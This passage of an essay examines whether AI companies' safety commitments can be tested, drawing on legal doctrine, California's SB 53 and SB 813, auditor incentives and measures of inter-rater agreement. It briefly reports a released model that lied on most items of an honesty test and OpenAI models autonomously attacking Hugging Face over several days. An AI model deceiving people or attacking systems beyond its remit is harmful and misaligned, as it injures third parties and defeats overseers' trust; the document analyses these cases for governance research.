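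xAI's framework shows what happens when a company does write a number. Under the version of August 2025, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, and explained that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The figure left xAI no room to argue that the model was honest enough, so it had to argue for an exception instead. Unless the framework contained that exception, every rule in the table would find a breach.

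### Facts that no rule can settle

Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity clause, they would still have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and the evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the model succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and the company thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks. Legal doctrine can determine who loses if this evidence is inconclusive, but it can't establish what the model could do.

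Later events don't settle the question either. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model attacked Hugging Face over several days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, took the attack as clear proof of long-range autonomy. It is weak evidence about a different model released in February, but much stronger evidence that OpenAI needed the disputed safeguards by July, even on its own reading.

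The same attack led to a further argument about wording. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical cyber threshold until the company had specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that Johnston acknowledged this phrase left room for dispute. But a model can also reach the threshold by carrying out a new kind of attack on a "hardened" target with only a general goal, whatever the severity of the flaws it uses. Whether Hugging Face was hardened depends partly on what the word means and partly on the state of its defences, which engineers could examine.

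In the Google dispute, the missing facts are what the company had tested before 25 March 2025 and when outside testers got access. In the Deep Think case, someone with Google's records could quickly establish which model people were using. For OpenAI's risk tiers, it matters whether the company assessed loss of control without publishing the result or never assessed it. Either would be a failure to report, but if OpenAI never made the assessment, its statement that it "currently" estimates the risk would also be false.

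No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the three disputes by early December 2026. The Seoul and White House texts don't name anyone to judge Google's compliance. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't rely on SB 53. An investigator could still resolve much of the argument over risk tiers by asking OpenAI for any assessment of Astra's loss-of-control risk dated before its release.

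## Whether "adequate" can be given a meaning that someone can test

Courts and regulators in other fields regularly apply words like "adequate", "appropriate" and "reasonable", so an AI safety commitment isn't untestable just because it contains them. A reader can test whether such a commitment has been met once someone has settled whether cost counts, how much risk is too much and who has the burden of proof. The harder problem is evidence, because nobody can yet estimate the risk of the worst harms from AI well enough to apply a numerical test with confidence. The result therefore often depends on who has the burden of proof.

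### Whether cost counts

The US Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that it would generally order safety upgrades at already licensed plants only if the extra protection justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in court, arguing that the NRC should never consider cost.

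In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted neither position in full. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and enforce it, without considering cost, even if a plant's owner says it cannot afford to comply. Once a plant has reached that level of protection, the NRC may order further improvements and weigh their costs against their benefits. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it let cost influence what level counted as adequate. According to the NRC, the courts upheld its 1988 replacement rule, which excludes cost from the definition of adequate protection.

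The court accepted that adequate protection leaves some risk, but it called the phrase "not a self-defining concept" and left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide how much risk is allowed. "Adequate" is testable in nuclear law mainly because a regulator turns it into detailed requirements that inspectors can check. An AI company that uses the word in its own framework has no regulator to do this.

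The ruling would still help rebut Harrow if it promised "adequate" safeguards and then argued that weaker ones would do because hospitals urgently need its model. The court relied on the reasoning in an earlier nuclear decision that a power plant "is no safer because it is needed", and the same is true of a model.

British safety law takes cost into account but favours safety. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, unless they could prove that this wasn't "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains. A roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Court of Appeal ruled for Edwards's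 widow. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could escape liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The *Edwards* test requires a company to adopt a safeguard unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The company must therefore sometimes spend more than the benefits are worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would rule out. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

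There is no formula for the cases in between. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb, which HSE lists, that costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. It is uncertain whether the disproportion must still be "gross". Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* interprets a 2011 Supreme Court ruling on factory noise as requiring only some disproportion, but HSE's guidance keeps the older test. Industry still uses this kind of analysis. For example, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) is a newly revised guide for pipeline operators.

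Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes a third approach. It requires security "appropriate to the risk" and lists implementation costs among the factors to consider, but doesn't specify how much weight they get. "Adequate", "reasonably practicable" and "appropriate" can therefore lead to different legal results, although AI companies' frameworks often use such words as if they were interchangeable.

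### One safeguard, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. Harrow estimates that its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. A monitoring system would halve the chance, saving an expected $5 million a year, but would cost $20 million a year.

Suppose Harrow's framework sets an absolute threshold, under which it won't release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an attack. Monitoring would reduce the chance only to 1 in 2,000, so Harrow can't release the model even with monitoring, whatever the monitoring costs.

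A cost-benefit test gives the opposite result. Judge Learned Hand wrote the best-known legal version in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In his formula, someone is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Monitoring only halves P, so its cost should be compared with the reduction in P × L. Harrow would be spending $20 million to reduce the expected loss by $5 million, so under this test it can release the model without monitoring.

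Under gross disproportion, the result depends on the factor used, because the costs are four times the benefits. With a factor of ten, Harrow would have to spend up to $50 million a year, so it must install the monitoring before release. With a factor of three, its limit would be $15 million, and it could probably release without the monitoring. But Harrow should be careful about relying on such a narrow margin. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a cost that exceeds the limit by less than this isn't compelling evidence against a safeguard.

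The tests can also be combined. HSE doesn't let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, so British law has something like an absolute threshold as well.

### What nobody can estimate well

These verdicts all assume that Harrow's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right. The table shows what happens if the true chance is ten times higher or lower and everything else stays the same.

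| Yearly chance without monitoring | Expected yearly saving | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Cost-benefit test | Gross disproportion, factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | Don't release | Install monitoring | Install monitoring |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | Don't release | Release without it | Install monitoring |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | Release without it | Release without it | Release without it |

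Two experts who agree on the test could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the chance of a disaster. This problem affects rare disasters in every industry. HSE's checklist uses the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, eliminating the risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300, or £93,000 after multiplying by a factor of ten. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, both figures would be a hundred times larger.

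Chemical engineers can draw on records of how often valves and pipes fail, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks "can seem unclear" compared with those of nuclear power. Harrow would have to guess how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many would use its model, and how many would have succeeded anyway, perhaps with a competitor's model.

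It is nearly as hard to know whether monitoring would halve the chance. Testers can measure how many of their own attacks it stops, but real attackers may have more time and different skills. Once one of them publishes a method that works, others can copy it. The damage is also uncertain, and a small chance of an attack that kills millions could matter more to the calculation than all the more likely outcomes combined.

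Harrow knows much more about the cost of monitoring than about its benefit, because it can get quotes for staff and computing power. This makes it easy to dismiss a safeguard by comparing a firm cost with a speculative benefit. HSE defends its bias towards safety partly because the bias compensates to some extent for imprecise estimates, which are usually most uncertain for rare, severe events. But a tenfold bias can't compensate for an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

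### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof matters more when there is no number to test "adequate" against. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The agency replied that it had taken all the necessary precautions.

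In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful cyberattack doesn't by itself prove that an organisation's security was inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risks, not eliminate them. But the organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate. The court reasoned that if victims had to prove the opposite, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

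The court also said that a judge should first identify the risks, including how likely and how severe they are, and then ask whether the measures suited those risks. The organisation has some discretion in choosing measures, but the judge must examine what they were, how staff applied them and how well they worked in practice. An expert's report can't settle the matter automatically, and it may be unnecessary if, for example, there is a recent review by an independent public authority.

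This approach would suit many AI commitments. If someone got past Harrow's safeguards, that wouldn't prove them inadequate, but Harrow would have to produce its test results and monitoring records. A well-written security plan wouldn't help Harrow if its staff had ignored the alerts. The standard resembles the due diligence that the ICJ required of states in its climate opinion.

The Eleventh Circuit, an American appeals court, reached a very different result in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had a music-sharing program on her computer, against company policy, and it exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered it to run a programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The court threw out the order for holding LabMD to "an indeterminable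 standard of reasonableness".

The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order by arguing that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, "x". The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable programme needs x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The FTC loses, because it must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence and nothing in the order shows which expert is right. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was helping to run the company.

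If the same two experts appeared in a GDPR case and the judge couldn't choose between them, the organisation would lose instead. The word "reasonable" is about as vague as "appropriate", so the difference comes mostly from the burden of proof and from how the court has to use the word. The European judges were explaining how to assess past security in a claim for compensation, whereas the American judges were reviewing an order about future conduct, with penalties of up to $41,484 a day for each violation. The American court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unlawful and still rejected the order.

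*LabMD* therefore shows that a court order needs more detail than the promise behind it, not that nobody can judge whether safeguards were adequate. The judges suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs. California's courts don't have to follow the Eleventh Circuit, but if Attorney General Bonta proves his allegation that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, he would still be wise to ask the court to order specific measures.

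A developer facing a penalty under SB 53 might also cite *LabMD* and argue that it had no fair warning of what "adequate" required. That argument would be weaker than LabMD's, because the developer chose the word for its own framework, while the order against LabMD was written by the FTC.

### What the rest of the industry does

If nobody can calculate what is reasonable, a court can look at what other companies do, as courts have long done in negligence cases. Negligence law compensates people for harm caused by someone else's carelessness, whether or not anyone made a promise. The injured person must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm.

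Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. As Kierans and colleagues recount, an American court held in 1932 that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty because the tug had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. HSE similarly warns that even a universal practice may not be good enough. It also tells its staff not to treat a high standard as compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. By that reasoning, one developer's unusually strict framework wouldn't automatically bind its competitors.

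What a company knows can raise the standard it has to meet. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned knitting workers exposed to noise of 85 to 90 decibels, when an official code from 1972 recommended a limit of 90. By three votes to two, the court held that an average employer could rely on the code until 1988, when a proposal for a lower limit became generally known, and then had two years to adapt. But two companies had understood the danger by the start of 1983, so they were potentially liable from 1985, five years before the rest. The leading AI developers run tests on their unreleased models that nobody else can run. A developer that learns of a danger from these tests would have trouble defending itself by citing a code that doesn't mention it.

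Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They are right that a standard can matter in court without a statute behind it, since an injured person could point to a recommended safeguard that the developer skipped. But this is much weaker than a duty to comply. Without an injury there is usually no case, and even with one, the victim has to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented it. Many voluntary standards also describe good processes in general terms, so a court that used one to define "reasonable" could find equally vague terms.

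Contracts that promise "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts" raise a similar problem, and courts enforce them fairly often. Judge Friendly, who decided the chicken case, also decided *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979). Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high, because the seller received a royalty on each barrel. Falstaff then cut its support for the brand to improve its own profits, and sales collapsed. Friendly held that Falstaff didn't have to bankrupt itself, but it couldn't put profit first whatever happened to Ballantine's sales. The court used the sales of comparable brewers to help estimate what the seller had lost.

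A contract can make such a clause easier to apply by saying what the company's efforts should be compared with. Some contracts define reasonable efforts as what similar companies would do, and others as what the company does for its own most important products. Harrow could promise to put as much effort into testing safeguards as it puts into testing whether the model works for paying customers, and an auditor could compare the budgets. But Harrow could keep that promise and still release a dangerous model, because the promise covers only effort. A clause that uses similar companies as the comparison would also become weaker if those companies all lowered their standards.

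### "We believe our safeguards are sufficient"

Companies often say only that they believe their safeguards are adequate, which avoids promising that they are. The US Supreme Court considered this kind of wording in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

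The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* that an opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company can still be liable if it didn't sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out important facts about its investigation or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. For example, a company that says it believes it is obeying the law, without having consulted a lawyer, may mislead investors even if it is sincere.

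Suppose Harrow writes, "We believe our safeguards are sufficient to prevent serious misuse." If Harrow never tested them, the statement is misleading, as it probably would be under the FTC's policy on deception. If its own security team got past them in two days and Harrow didn't mention that, the statement is probably misleading too. If one engineer had doubts but thorough tests found no serious weakness, Harrow could omit the doubts, because readers don't expect every fact to support an opinion. And if Harrow tested carefully, disclosed what it found and was still wrong, it wouldn't be liable under *Omnicare*.

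The ruling interprets only Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements that companies file when they offer securities to the public. Section 11 lets buyers sue over untrue statements and misleading omissions (Gibson Dunn, 2015). A system card isn't a registration statement, so Section 11 would apply only if Harrow repeated the claim in a registration statement. SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances" raises similar questions, and a court might draw on *Omnicare* to answer them.

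These questions are easier to answer than whether the safeguards were sufficient, because an investigator can use dated records to find out which tests Harrow ran, what the results were and who saw them before publication, without estimating the chance of an attack. But the answers show only whether Harrow was honest and had a reasonable basis for its belief. A developer that says "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" has promised less than one that says "our safeguards will be sufficient", and readers can hold it to the stronger promise only if it made that promise elsewhere.

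## Who should decide, and whether different judges agree

No single body is well placed to decide whether an AI company kept a safety commitment. The people who know most about a model usually work for its developer, while judges are independent but rely on others for technical knowledge. The best arrangement is probably for an outside reviewer with guaranteed access to establish what the company did, and for a regulator or court to settle any remaining dispute over what it had promised. Research on how people read texts suggests that careful readers disagree more than they expect to, which is a reason to use several judges, although judges can also agree because they share the same bias.

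### What each candidate knows and can demand

| Who decides | Technical knowledge | Access to records | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's officers or board | High | Full | Low | Can give orders to staff |
| Paid auditor | Often high | Whatever the contract or law provides | Depends on who chooses and pays | Usually none |
| Watchdog group | Varies | Public documents and leaks | High, though it may be campaigning for a cause | None, apart from publicity |
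| Regulator | Varies | Whatever the law lets it demand | Usually high, but open to political pressure | Subpoenas and fines |
| Court | Low, so it relies on experts | Broad, once a case is under way | High | Binding orders |
| Arbitrator | High, if the parties choose an expert | Set by the parties' agreement | Depends on who appoints | Binding award, if the company consented |

If critics claimed that Harrow's safeguards were inadequate, Harrow's safety committee could read every test result within days. But its members would be judging their employer, and perhaps a release they had approved themselves. A board can be more detached than management, and OpenAI's agreement with two states gives a committee the power to hold back a model. Few companies describe such checks in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored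 seven of twelve companies zero on involving internal auditors.

Outside auditors can combine expertise with some independence, but how they are paid matters. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under the usual system, auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for airborne particles, when 59% were breaking it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

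AI audits may face a similar problem. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, the units in which companies charge for running a model, and that OpenAI paid for them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the model METR used belonged to the same family as those that took part in the attack. An investigator who depends on the investigated company for money and tools would find it harder to continue if that company objected, though neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong.

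Watchdog groups don't have that dependence. But the Midas Project had only public documents for its complaints against OpenAI, so it couldn't check whether the company had unpublished assessments.

A regulator can demand such records, though getting them may take a long time. California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In a lawsuit filed seven weeks later, he alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If so, even a state government with subpoena power couldn't get the facts quickly. Regulators can also lack technical staff, which the European Union tried to address by appointing 60 independent experts in June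 2026.

Courts have stronger powers than arbitrators, including the power to punish people who defy their orders, but they can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. Arbitration is often quicker, and the parties can choose an arbitrator who understands AI. But an arbitrator has authority only over those who agreed to arbitration, and American courts rarely correct an arbitrator's misreading of a contract. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court wrote that the arbitrator's interpretation holds, "however good, bad, or ugly". Arbitration is also usually private, which suits a commercial dispute better than a promise to the public.

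### When one party's satisfaction is the test

Many contracts make one party the judge of the other's performance by requiring that the work satisfy that party. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), an artist's agent promised a man a portrait of his dead daughter and told him he needn't take it unless he was perfectly satisfied. The man disliked the portrait and refused to pay. The Michigan Supreme Court held that he owed nothing, whatever other people thought of it.

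When a contract lets one party decide whether a condition has been met, courts require that party to judge honestly. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre, provided that a broker obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, because he could always claim to be dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court held that the developer's promise was binding because he had to assess the leases in good faith.

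For matters such as mechanical fitness or commercial quality, courts often ask instead whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. In *Morin v. Baystone* (1983), General Motors rejected the aluminium walls of a factory extension because their finish looked uneven when viewed from a sharp angle in bright sunlight. The contract made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final. A federal appeal court still applied the reasonable-person test, because the building was an ordinary factory and the parties probably did not mean the supplier's payment to depend on one person's taste. Section 228 of the Restatement also gives preference to the reasonable-person test wherever it is practicable.

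Suppose Harrow promises to release a model only "when our safety committee is satisfied with its safeguards". If the committee honestly but carelessly approves weak safeguards, Harrow has kept the promise under the good-faith test in *Mattei* but broken it under the reasonable-person test in *Morin*. Safeguards are more like factory walls than portraits because they have a function that experts can examine, so the reasonable-person test fits better unless Harrow clearly reserved the decision to the committee's own judgement.

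These contracts also differ from most AI commitments in who judges the work. The father in *Gibson* was judging a portrait that someone else had made for him, whereas companies judge their own work under the Seoul promise to continue developing a model "only if they assess" that its risk is below a threshold. Courts have less reason to be generous to a party that judges its own work.

### Clauses under which a state judges itself

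The same difficulty arises when a treaty lets states assess their own conduct. The international whaling convention lets a government permit killing whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Japan used this exception for an Antarctic programme that aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia argued that the programme wasn't really for research.

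In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ held that a state's own view can't settle whether its whaling is for scientific research. The court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It didn't judge the merit of those aims or whether officials had hidden motives. Japan had done little to examine whether it could use non-lethal methods instead. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. It had also fallen far short of its catch targets and taken no humpbacks, yet it maintained that the programme could still produce useful results. This suggested that the targets were larger than the research needed. By twelve votes to four, the court held that the permits fell outside the exception for scientific research.

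The wording in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) gave the state more freedom. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia relied on a clause that lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the WTO panel had no power to review its decision.

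The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it, because the words "which it considers" don't apply to those conditions. Russia could define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be plausibly connected to those interests. The further an emergency was from armed conflict, the more fully a state would have to explain its interests. Russia met these requirements and won.

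The panel's method, applied to the Seoul promise, would leave a company some discretion over how to assess a risk. An outsider could still check whether the company assessed the risk before continuing and whether its conclusion was plausible given its own test results. Under the ICJ's method, the outsider could also ask whether the tests could detect the danger. If Harrow tested for biological risks using only multiple-choice questions, its assessment might pass the WTO panel's review but would probably fail the ICJ's. The ICJ's approach seems the better model because the Seoul text contains no phrase as strong as "which it considers necessary".

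### Who checks compliance under SB 53

Under SB 53, nobody routinely checks whether a developer follows its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the office has to find out about a violation first. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical incidents and summaries of the risks of internal use, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but with the information anonymised and combined, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An outsider couldn't use that report to check whether a particular company kept its promise.

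Legislators had considered independent third-party audits. An outline of the bill in *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) includes a section on them, but the enacted law doesn't require them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without such verification, the state might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. The disputes over OpenAI's frameworks support this criticism, since outsiders found both alleged violations by reading what the company had published. A company is much less likely to be accused of breaking its framework if its public documents show no sign of it.

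*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's basic design, in which companies choose their own risk practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies verify their claims. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The contributors' later jobs show how small the pool of experts is. One writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

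California took a step towards verification in September 2026 with SB 813. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Judging by the Gujarat experiment, that safeguard is too weak on its own, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client.

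No developer has to hire one of these organisations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft gave developers a strong incentive to do so, because if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This removes most of the incentive, but it also prevents a lenient auditor from protecting a careless developer from liability. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was setting its own rules before national and international standards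 were ready.

Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its new AI safety law, which includes a duty to follow their own frameworks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. "Substantially" is as vague as many of the promises under review, so auditors will be the first to interpret both the law and the frameworks. Readers will probably learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall verdict.

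Companies could also arrange such checks themselves. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out options for who would review a company, what the reviewer could see and how much the public would learn. They acknowledge that reviews cost money and could leak sensitive information. A review would be most useful for questions of fact, such as whether Harrow ran a promised test before release. The reviewer would have no more authority than any other expert to judge whether Harrow's safeguards were "adequate", unless the framework defined the word. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations.

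### Measuring agreement

If the outcome depends heavily on who judges a commitment, its wording gives neither the company nor the public much guidance. The simplest measure is how often two judges reach the same verdict, but this can mislead, because two people who both answer "kept" almost every time will agree often even if they guess. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

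alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two readers each judge ten commitments. Both answer "kept" on seven and "broken" on one, and they differ on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Their 20 verdicts include 16 "kept" and four "broken". The chance that two of these verdicts drawn at random would differ is 2 × 16/20 × 4/19, or about 0.34. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.34, or about 0.41.

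Now suppose the readers again agree on eight of the ten, but both answer "kept" on four of those and "broken" on the other four. Chance disagreement rises to 0.53 and alpha to 0.62, although the readers agreed just as often. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

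Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the pledges.

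The pledges didn't say what would count as keeping them, so the researchers wrote their own criteria. For example, they counted a company as "empowering" its trust and safety team if it identified the team and documented that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Meta got credit for "protecting children" because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Another reader could reasonably have scored both indicators differently.

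Two of the researchers first scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", but it doesn't correct for chance. With yes-or-no scores, the disagreement expected by chance can't be much above half, so alpha across all the scores was at most about 0.51, well below Krippendorff's minimum. The two scorers were colleagues who worked from the same documents and refined their criteria as disagreements came up. The whole team then discussed each disputed score and agreed on a final one, so the published table looks more certain than the first round of scoring was.

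Stelling and colleagues scored the text of twelve frameworks, rather than companies' conduct, on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the 2026 revision, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Vague wording lowered the scores, since "we may consider" earned less than "we will". A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

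One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't measure how often people working separately would have agreed. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The paper discloses this, but readers can't tell whether G42's framework is better than most or just closer to SaferAI's idea of a good one.

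Other assessors rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Much of the gap arises because AI Lab Watch also considered what the companies do. We therefore need to check that two judges were answering the same question before asking whether they agree.

### How ordinary readers differ

Experiments on everyday words suggest that a judge's method affects the verdict. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia asked judges, law students and members of the public whether various things counted as, for example, a "vehicle". Some relied on their own understanding of the word, while others used a dictionary definition or examples from a large collection of texts. People using the dictionary tended to include more things than those relying on their own understanding, and people using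 the examples tended to include fewer. Judges who all consult the same dictionary might therefore agree with one another and still misjudge how the public reads a promise.

In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) asked nearly 1,000 law students whether passages from statutes were ambiguous. The answers depended strongly on which outcome the students favoured, but that bias disappeared when the researchers asked instead whether ordinary readers would agree on the meaning. A panel judging Harrow's promise should therefore be asked how other people would read it, rather than whether the panel members find it clear. Their predictions may still be poor. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) found that both judges and laypeople overestimated how many others shared their reading of a contract.

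People disagree especially widely about what words for probability mean, and these words matter in any promise about risk. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), his account of the episode, reports answers from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

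Publishing a definition doesn't ensure that readers apply it. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people reading the panel's sentences typically took the phrase to mean a lower probability, even when they could consult the definitions. Their estimates came closer to the intended range when the sentence itself included the numbers. A framework that defines "unlikely" in a glossary could have the same problem.

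### AI models as interpreters

An AI model could read a framework in seconds and give every company's promises the same attention, and some judges have already tried using one. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The answers varied in wording but mostly agreed in substance. Repeating one question only shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, not how they would change if the judge had phrased the question differently.

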